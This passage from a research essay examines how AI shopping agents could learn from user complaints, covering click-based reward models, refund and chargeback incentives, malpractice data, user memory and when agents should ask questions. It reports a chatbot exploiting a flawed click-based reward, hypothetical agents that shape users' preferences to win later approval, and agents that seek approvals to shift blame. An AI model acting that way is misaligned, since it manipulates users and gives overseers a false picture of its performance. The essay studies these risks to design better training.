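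Messages wrongly labeled as complaints would also produce a gap. If the user had moved on to a new question, a reply to that question would lose when judged as a reply to the old one. The automatic labels were wrong often enough that this could explain a good part of the effect.

The reward model may be unreliable too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used it to compare answers from two small chatbots before and after training. A human judge preferred the trained version's answers 69% of the time for one chatbot and 81.5% for the other, but the reward model scored them higher only 48% and 60% of the time.

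One result in the study also gives some reason to doubt that complaints add a lot. When the stronger model revised an answer with the complaint in view, the revision beat the model's own fresh answer in only 48% of direct comparisons in LMSYS and 44% in WildChat. If the complaints had contained vital new information, revisions that used it should have won easily. Perhaps a capable model could often work out what the user wanted from the request alone, in which case the original chatbot fell short of what a better one would have done. A revision may also inherit faults from the answer it revises.

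The gap is therefore decent evidence that some complaints go beyond the request, but it is a poor measure of how many do. A more direct test would be to show people the request and the complaint together and ask whether the request already covered what the user complained about. This would be fairly easy with shopping agents, because their instructions contain only a few terms.

### Training on the reasons

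If complaints often contain unstated preferences, training on them should teach a model to guess what users leave out. Liu and colleagues tested this by training small models on 20,000 conversations at a time. The scores below are for one of them, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat data. WildBench's questions are longer and more detailed than MT-Bench's short ones.

| What the model learned from | MT-Bench | WildBench |
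|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Which replies drew praise or complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Stronger model's fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Stronger model's fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Stronger model's revisions, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Learning from the content of complaints helped most on short questions and did the most harm on long ones. Another small model, Mistral-7B, improved on long questions after training on any of the stronger model's answers, though the revisions helped least. Its results on short questions were mixed.

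Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. For example, an agent that has seen many complaints about heavy headphones might choose a light pair for a user who asked for the best sound and said weight didn't matter. This is only one possible explanation, since the long questions are also harder in general. It is still a reason to keep unstated preferences apart from errors, even when the complaints are sincere, because a preference for light headphones applies only to the users who have it, whereas exceeding a price limit is an error for any user who sets one.

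### What a click might be about

A thumbs-down comes without any reason, so a reward model has to infer one from the conversation. Nie and colleagues found that their models of users' clicks often picked up on something other than the quality of the reply:

- **Clarifying questions.** Because users tend to save their thumbs-up for the final answer, the model preferred long answers to clarifying questions.
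- **Farewells.** Thumbs-up clicks clustered around goodbyes, as hearts did on Meta's other chatbot.
- **Earlier mood.** The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in previous turns.
- **Type of conversation.** The ratio of positive to negative clicks differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score well by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply.

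A user's earlier mood would matter a lot when they rate a shopping agent. Someone still annoyed about Monday's late parcel may give a thumbs-down to a good search on Tuesday. The rating would be sincere, but it would reflect the late parcel rather than the search, and the reward model would learn to predict Tuesday's rating from Monday's irritation.

The clicks still contained useful information. In a small study, the models for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation ranked versions of the chatbot in much the same way as a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. But when training optimizes heavily for a signal that is only roughly right, the chatbot learns to exploit the signal's errors.

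Meta's team saw this happen with version 12 of the chatbot. A reward model built from user traffic scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, far more than usual, while one built from internal testers' conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, users who engaged with the chatbot did so 2.9% less than before. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

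Partly because of this failure, Meta uses the click models only to help choose training examples. For each prompt, a chatbot writes several candidate replies, and the team keeps the best one if its score is high enough. The click models' predictions count as additional scores in this ranking, so they can affect which reply is chosen from those the chatbot would have written anyway, but they can't keep pushing it towards ever more flattering farewells. A company could use complaints about its shopping agent in the same cautious way, for example to choose between two purchases that both satisfy the user's instructions.

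### When a refund depends on fault

Unlike a click or a comment, a complaint can earn the user a refund. Suppose the user in C paid $180 for headphones that, after an expensive car repair, are now worth only $100 to them. Returning them for a full refund would leave the user $80 better off. If the seller refunds only faulty goods or mistaken orders, the user gains nothing by admitting to a change of mind, but gains $80 if they allege a fault and the claim succeeds. Someone willing to lie would find the claim worth trying if it had any real chance of success. American Express's planned cover for agent errors would similarly tempt users to blame the agent falsely.

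*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide by the law firm Goodwin for companies that handle or accept payments made by AI agents, explains why customers might misstate their reasons in American card disputes. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a customer can dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds after a reasonable investigation, the card issuer credits the customer, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. Someone who merely dislikes what the agent chose therefore has an incentive to claim that they didn't accept it or that it wasn't delivered as agreed. Goodwin adds that someone who regrets a purchase can also plausibly argue that the agent exceeded its authority, because users seldom define its limits precisely.

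People with a real grievance can make the same argument. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could dispute the ticket as unauthorised, arguing that a usable ticket was an implied condition. The agent did err, because nearly anyone booking a flight would expect to be able to catch it. The error is better described as carelessness, but disputing the ticket as unauthorised may be the user's only way to get a refund.

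Debit cards fall under Regulation E instead, which presumes that a payment is authorised once the customer has given an agent the means to make it, even if the agent then exceeds its instructions. Two users disputing charges for the same $230 headphones might give different reasons because they paid with different types of card. A company that reads those reasons as descriptions of what the agent did would mistake some effects of payment law for the agent's behaviour.

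### What dispute statistics record

The reason codes that card networks use for reversed payments do not include regret. *Chargebacks* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan, 2016), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study of payments that card issuers had reversed, groups the codes into seven categories: fraud, goods not received, product quality, cancellation, missing information, processing errors and authorisation problems. A customer who regrets a purchase has to use one of these or go without a refund. The issuer chooses the code, so it may translate the customer's reason into a category that the network accepts.

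The data cover October 2013 to September 2014. Fraud accounted for 53% of Visa and Mastercard reversals, and product quality, including goods not as described, for about 7%. Merchants bore the loss in 84% of the quality cases. A customer who regretted a purchase and complained about quality would therefore have had a good chance of winning once the issuer began a reversal. However, the figures don't include disputes that the issuer rejected at the start.

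More recent figures differ. According to CFPB's *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), a report by the American consumer finance regulator, cardholders disputed $9.8 billion in credit card charges in 2024, and issuers reversed $5.9 billion. On general-purpose cards, the most common reason was a cancelled recurring payment, such as a subscription, at 40% of disputes. In a consumer survey for Mastercard's *Chargebacks* (2026), the most common reason was a delivery problem, such as an item that never arrived or the wrong item.

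These sources count different things in different years, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much the most common "reason" depends on who records it and at what stage. None of the figures come from checking stated reasons against what actually happened, so they can't show how many people misstate their reasons.

The term "friendly fraud" makes it harder to tell mistakes from lies, because Mastercard's report applies it both to customers who dispute a legitimate charge they don't recognise and to customers who lie to avoid paying. Three quarters of disputing customers went to their card issuer without contacting the merchant. When customers did ask the merchant first, the merchant settled 44% of cases just by answering their question. This suggests that many disputes start with confusion, though the customers who asked first may have been unusually reasonable.

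Users will probably often be confused about purchases an agent makes for them, since they may never have seen the shop's name. A message such as "This is the headphone order you approved on Monday" could prevent some false allegations without accusing the user.

Mastercard has a commercial interest in how companies handle disputes, although it describes the research as independent. Consumers reported winning about nine in ten disputes. If that rate applied to the user in C, a false allegation would be worth $72 on average.

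### Returns without a reason

Accepting returns without asking who was at fault removes most of this incentive. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer usually pays to send the goods back.

If postage is $10, the user in C can now gain $70 by telling the truth. Claiming a defect might get them free postage, so lying would gain them at most $10 more, down from $72. The user in B can return the headphones and buy them again at the lower price, and the user in D can return the heavy pair without claiming it is faulty.

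Users still have some incentive to lie when the right has expired or doesn't apply. A user who changes their mind on day 20 gains nothing by admitting it, unless the shop has a more generous policy of its own. The right also doesn't cover hotel stays or tickets for events on a fixed date, which are purchases people often have reason to regret. A company should therefore be warier of an alleged error in a concert booking than of the same allegation about headphones that the user could have sent back.

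No-fault returns also make it harder to learn from complaints. The user in A, whose agent overspent, can return the headphones without mentioning the price limit. If the shop asks for a reason anyway, the user has little cause to lie but also little cause to answer carefully, and may tick the first box on the list. The company could still find the overspending by comparing the receipt with the instruction.

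A shop could also get more honest reasons by settling the refund before asking what went wrong, and by telling users that their answer can't affect it. It could then check how much the old rules had distorted people's reasons by comparing the share of "defective" returns before and after the change. It could also check whether reports of defects in a headphone model jump in the week after its price falls. If they do, the extra reports are unlikely to reflect real defects.

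### Malpractice claims as an audited complaint system

In medicine, unusually, researchers have checked a large number of complaints against detailed records. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues took a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Doctors with the relevant specialty reviewed the insurers' files and the medical records, spending an average of 1.6 hours on each claim.

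The reviewers first decided whether the patient had suffered harm. If so, they considered 17 possible contributing factors and then judged whether the harm was due to an error, meaning that someone had failed to carry out a plan as intended or had chosen the wrong plan. They scored this judgement from 1 (little or no evidence of error) to 6 (virtually certain), and a score of 4 or more counted as an error.

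Only 3% of claims involved no apparent harm. In the 1,404 cases with an injury and a judgement about error, the results were:

| | Patient received payment | Patient received nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | 653 | 236 |
| **No error** | 145 | 370 |

About 63% of these malpractice claims involved an error. Among paid claims the share was 82%, so the legal process did add information. But 39% of the unpaid claims, 236 in all, also involved errors, and using payment as the training label would have marked them as good care. Reaching this level of accuracy took an average of five years from injury to closure, and administrative costs came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation.

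Studdert and colleagues think that in the 37% of claims without an error, patients and their lawyers often couldn't tell what had happened until the claim brought out the records and expert opinions. These claims don't fit the pattern expected of people gambling on a weak claim, who should prefer close calls with severe injuries, where the chance of winning is reasonable and the payment large. Injuries were about as severe as in the other claims, and in more than half of the claims without an error, the reviewers saw little or no evidence of one. In an interview for Harvard Risk Management Foundation's *Legal Report Rational Court Results for Med mal*, Studdert said the team had tried to avoid calling such claims frivolous.

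The reviewers' verdicts were also imperfect labels. When a second doctor reviewed a tenth of the files, agreement on error was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.80 for surgery and 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. A mistake during an operation resembles a broken price limit, but a missed diagnosis often depends on what a careful doctor would have thought to check, just as D depends on what a careful shopper would have thought to ask. Reviewers of an agent's work will probably disagree most about this second kind of question.

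The reviewers could also see whether each patient had been paid, because the team had no practical way to remove this from the files. Studdert and colleagues think this probably led the reviewers to find slightly too few errors, since only 56% of patients received payment. Knowing how badly the patient had fared could have led them to find too many, just as it led the anaesthetists to judge the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

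A company shouldn't expect 63% of complaints about its shopping agent to be justified. A thumbs-down takes a second, but a malpractice claim takes years and usually a lawyer who earns nothing if the case is lost, which should discourage many weak claims. In both medicine and shopping, though, a lack of complaints doesn't show a lack of errors. Earlier studies found that the great majority of patients injured by negligence never sue.

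A person who complains may know little about what went wrong. Just as a patient can't easily tell a surgeon's mistake from an unavoidable complication, a user can't tell whether the 40-hour battery figure came from the listing or from the agent, so a wrong accusation may be an honest guess. Showing users the relevant part of the log before they file a complaint would reduce the guesswork, but it would also show a regretful user which allegations the log can't disprove.

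## What an agent should learn from regret it did not cause

Suppose a company reviews a complaint about a purchase and finds that the agent made no error. The user is still unhappy, and the company has to decide what, if anything, to change. It could ignore the complaint because the agent followed its instructions. It could accept the user's later judgement, on the view that people learn what they value by living with their choices. Or it could keep its finding about the purchase and update only the agent's model of this user.

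### Ignoring the complaint

The best argument for ignoring the complaint is that people can only delegate to an agent whose behaviour they can predict. A user who asks for headphones under $200 by Friday wants the agent to apply those terms without adjusting them for what other people regretted. In B, the price fell unexpectedly the next day, so the agent also has nothing to learn about shopping.

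When a user complains about a correct purchase, the company should record the purchase as correct rather than delete it from the training data. In the earlier example of concert tickets, the agent errs in 8% of purchases, and 30% of users with a correct purchase complain. If the company deletes the correct purchases that drew complaints, errors make up 11% of the remaining data, and the agent has a reason to avoid buying tickets.

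This policy fails in D, where the headphones were heavy. The agent may have had no reason to ask about weight the first time. But if it forgets the complaint and buys the same user another heavy pair next year, it will have made an error, because it could have known that weight matters to them.

### Siding with the later self

People sometimes learn what they value by regretting something. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and later said "it wasn't me". Their later judgement seems a better guide to what they wanted to say than their decision to send the drafts.

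In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight answers to which of a person's preferences should count when those preferences change. One answer, "final reward", judges everything an AI system did by the preferences the person ends up with. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this, since people rate replies in retrospect.

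Final reward gives a sensible answer in D, because someone who has worn the headphones for three hours knows better what they find comfortable. It is less useful in B, where only the user's information changed, and in C, where the agent would have had to foresee the car repair.

An agent can also influence what the later self wants, which is a more serious problem. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want more of them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores +100. Converting him produces a net gain by the third step if his preferences at each moment count, and immediately if only his final preferences count. A shopping agent judged by later satisfaction could similarly learn to persuade thrifty users that money doesn't matter, because they would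 then stop complaining about price drops.

### A sober rule and a tempted user

A user's earlier instruction can be more thoughtful than their later one. Suppose a user who is trying to save money writes on Sunday, "Never let me spend over $200 on headphones, even if I ask." On Friday night they see a $450 pair, tell the agent to buy it, and leave a thumbs-down when it refuses. They now regret Sunday's instruction, although they gave it more thought than Friday's.

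*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such cases to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. In the paper's model of online platforms, each user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. Each item has probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. A user who has already had enough will consume p/(1 − p) more items on average, which is one if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9. Even a platform that only wanted its users to be happy could mistake these long sessions for enjoyment.

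Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking side's preferences as the person's real ones. On this view, the agent should keep to Sunday's rule, because a thumbs-down is behaviour too and Friday's probably came from the impulsive side. However, the agent may not be able to tell temptation from new circumstances. If the user has just been hired to edit sound and needs better headphones by Monday, the rule is out of date. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) distinguishes between people who know they are prone to temptation, who benefit from binding themselves, and people who face uncertainty, who are better off staying flexible. Someone who sets a spending limit often faces both temptation and uncertainty.

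Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight of their answers either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. One of their own proposals lets the system act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. A free one-day hold on the $450 pair might qualify, since it spends none of Sunday's savings and keeps Friday's option open, but this is debatable because the hold also prolongs the temptation.

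The agent can settle this more easily when the user sets the limit. On Sunday, it can ask how the user wants to be able to lift the limit, for example by repeating the request the next morning. If the user never said that the limit should hold despite a later request, the agent should normally follow the newer instruction.

### Updating beliefs about one user

The third position treats a complaint as evidence about the person. Suppose 30% of buyers mind a heavy pair. Half of those who mind would complain about the weight, and so would 2% of the others. After a complaint, the probability that this user minds is

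(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 91%.

The agent knew only the 30% when it bought the headphones, so the purchase may still have been reasonable. Next time, it should use the 91%. The agent learns much less from the complaint in B, because nearly everyone would rather have paid $60 less. In C, it learns that money is tight this month, which will soon be out of date.

This seems the best of the three positions, but agents tend to apply what they remember too widely. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested for excessive personalisation, and agents with a memory of the user scored 26% to 61% worse than the same agents without one. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), truthful memories raised the failure rate on a test of flattery from 19% to between 37% and 45%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that outdated memories can still affect an answer even when the agent recognises the newer memory. A note such as "found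 350 g headphones uncomfortable after three hours, March 2026" is therefore safer than "prefers light products", which could lead the agent to buy a flimsy suitcase.

Agents can also store a lesson from an outcome that was just bad luck. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck* with 256 invented tasks, each with two tools and a log showing that one was clearly more reliable.

1. In a scripted run, an agent used the better tool, which failed by chance.
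2. A language model wrote a lesson from that run for future use.
3. A new session of the same model read the lesson and the full log, and chose a tool for the next run.

Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note. The effect varied widely between models and was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Telling the writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand cut the rate to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and inviting the writer to say if nothing needed to change, cut it to 3.1%. A system that writes memories from complaints should likewise be able to record that there is nothing to learn.

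### When regret becomes foreseeable

A single complaint about weight may be only regret, but a careful agent would take a thousand of them into account. If reviews show that 12% of buyers return a model because it is heavy, an agent that doesn't mention this has arguably failed to take reasonable care. The earlier purchases that revealed the problem were still correct decisions. If only the company has the return figures and doesn't share them with the agent, the company is at fault.

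Warnings have costs too, because everyone has to read them and they put off some buyers who would have been happy. A rough rule is to warn if

p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G.

On the left, p is the share of buyers who would regret the purchase, h is the chance that a warning would prevent this, and L is the loss they couldn't recover. On the right, c is the cost of reading the warning, f is the share of satisfied buyers it would put off, and G is the value each buyer put off would miss out on. Suppose h is one half, c is $0.25 and f is 2%. G is $70 for the headphones and $1 for a cheap cable that many buyers find too short.

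| Purchase | Share who regret it | Loss they can't recover | Benefit of warning | Cost of warning | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones, no returns | 12% | $100 | $6.00 | $1.48 | Yes |
| Headphones, free returns | 12% | $5 | $0.30 | $1.48 | No |
| Headphones that few regret, no returns | 1% | $100 | $0.50 | $1.64 | No |
| $3 cable, no returns | 12% | $3 | $0.18 | $0.27 | No |

The numbers are invented, but they show how frequency, stakes and reversibility can each change the answer. Failing to warn should count as an error for purchases well above the threshold. Reviewers will disagree about purchases close to it, as they do about D.

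The rule assumes that buyers can tell whether the warning applies to them. People often know whether heavy headphones bother them, but they don't know which week a shop will cut its prices. Warning every user about a possible sale would persuade some to wait, which in the earlier example costs them $4 on average. Frequent regret is therefore not enough to justify a warning, because a choice that is better on average can still turn out worse most of the time, as in Loewenfeld's experiment.

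Even when regret is predictable across a population, it may be hard to predict for one person. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) used phone and smartwatch data to predict which social media sessions people would regret. Given two sessions from the same person, only one of which they regretted, the predictions identified the regretted one about 74% of the time on average, but they were acceptably accurate by the usual standard for only about a quarter of users. How far people went beyond what they had intended explained regret about twice as well as how long they spent. An agent may therefore do better to ask what a purchase is for than to warn everyone who spends a lot.

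### Where each complaint should go

| Complaint | What should change | How |
|---|---|---|
| A, over the limit; E, false battery claim | General training | Penalise the step that went wrong |
| B, unannounced price drop | Nothing in the agent; perhaps the return policy | The shop could refund price differences for a week |
| C, change of mind | The return policy, if many users are stuck with unwanted goods | Record the purchase as correct |
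| D, one user dislikes the weight | Memory about that user | Note the product, the circumstances and the date |
| D, many users dislike the weight | The habit of asking or warning | Apply the rule above, and treat later failures to warn as errors |
| F, disagreement about "best" | Memory about that user | Note what "best" meant to them; change general training only if the choice was careless |
| A tempted user objects to their own rule | Nothing, if the rule was meant to survive such requests | Ask how to lift a rule when the user sets it |

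A single complaint can be useful to both the agent and the company. If a user returns a product because it is heavy and also mentions a false battery claim, the agent should remember that the weight bothered the user, and the company should correct the claim in training.

### The cost of asking

An agent could avoid many complaints like D by asking about everything, but that would burden the user, so it needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes asking when the expected benefit exceeds the user's effort. *CAPTURE* (2026) adds that users can answer wrongly, so the expected harm from the agent's error must exceed the user's effort plus the expected harm from a wrong answer. If the agent would misjudge the importance of weight for 30% of users, and 20% of users would answer wrongly, a question is worth asking only if the effort of answering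 is less than a tenth as bad for the user as a misjudgement.

The agent might also find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search old records, ask a busy person, or continue with other work. Suppose there is an even chance that past orders reveal what the user thinks about weight, and a search finds such evidence 80% of the time if it exists. The first search has a 40% chance of success, but if it fails, the second has only a 13% chance, so the agent should soon stop searching and ask. Asking early may be better if the agent has other work to do while it waits. In simulations where several agents shared one person, their policy cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

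*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents lose by asking fewer questions. Eight models handled customer service and shopping tasks for simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked. In one task, the user says only "Find me milks & creams" and keeps the diet, package size and price limit private. Each question used one to three units of the user's attention, plus extra units if it was hard to read or avoidable. Asking for a shopper's size preference can be valuable, but asking for a price is avoidable when the product page lists it.

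Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. Limiting them to between one and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Having the agent check each question against the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by another 13%, with little loss in score. Agents that asked more often did not tend to gain more from the answers.

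Agents don't generally ask too many questions, though. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which ten models consistently asked too few clarifying questions, and another in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking. Training on approval could make this worse, since users of Meta's chatbots often didn't reward clarifying questions. Training on complaints could lead agents to ask more if users complain mainly about preferences that the agent never asked about.

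### Approvals that shift the blame

Questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds, each with three firm requirements. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke one requirement.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
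|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the answers made the recommendations fit better. But among participants who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation when its fault involved a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% for other faults. They were also more satisfied with the assistant. A shopping agent that asks about colour and then exceeds the budget might therefore get better ratings than one that exceeds it without asking.

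Users can also come to approve requests without really checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of individual permission requests, although they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The company also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

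An agent trained to avoid complaints has an incentive to get users to approve purchases, because users may blame themselves for a purchase they approved. To remove this incentive, a company should judge the purchase from the log and give the agent no credit for the approval. The company can also occasionally show users a harmless test request with an obvious mistake, as Anthropic did, to check whether they still read what they approve.

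Fewer, better-timed confirmations can help. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) scheduled checks by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to find a mistake and redo the work. In a trial with 48 people, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and participants finished tasks 13.5% faster with it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether a step can be undone and asking for extra confirmation when it can't. A shopping agent could buy returnable headphones without asking, but ask before buying a non-refundable ticket.

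### Avoiding good risks

Agents can also reduce regret by avoiding risks that are worth taking. Suppose a pair of headphones is worth $250 to the user and costs $180 new or $90 refurbished. One refurbished pair in ten is faulty, and returning it for a refund costs the user $10 in trouble. Buying refurbished leaves the user $143 better off on average, compared with $70 for a new pair that always works. But if every user with a faulty pair complains, an agent that minimises complaints will buy new, which leaves its users $73 worse off per purchase on average.

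Most current models start out less cautious than this. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found most of them close to risk-neutral, choosing by the average outcome, although Claude Opus 5 strongly avoided risk in six of the situations tested. Training on complaints could push other models toward avoiding risk too. Some users want to avoid the trouble of a faulty pair, even at that price, so the agent could ask once whether they would accept refurbished goods and remember the answer.
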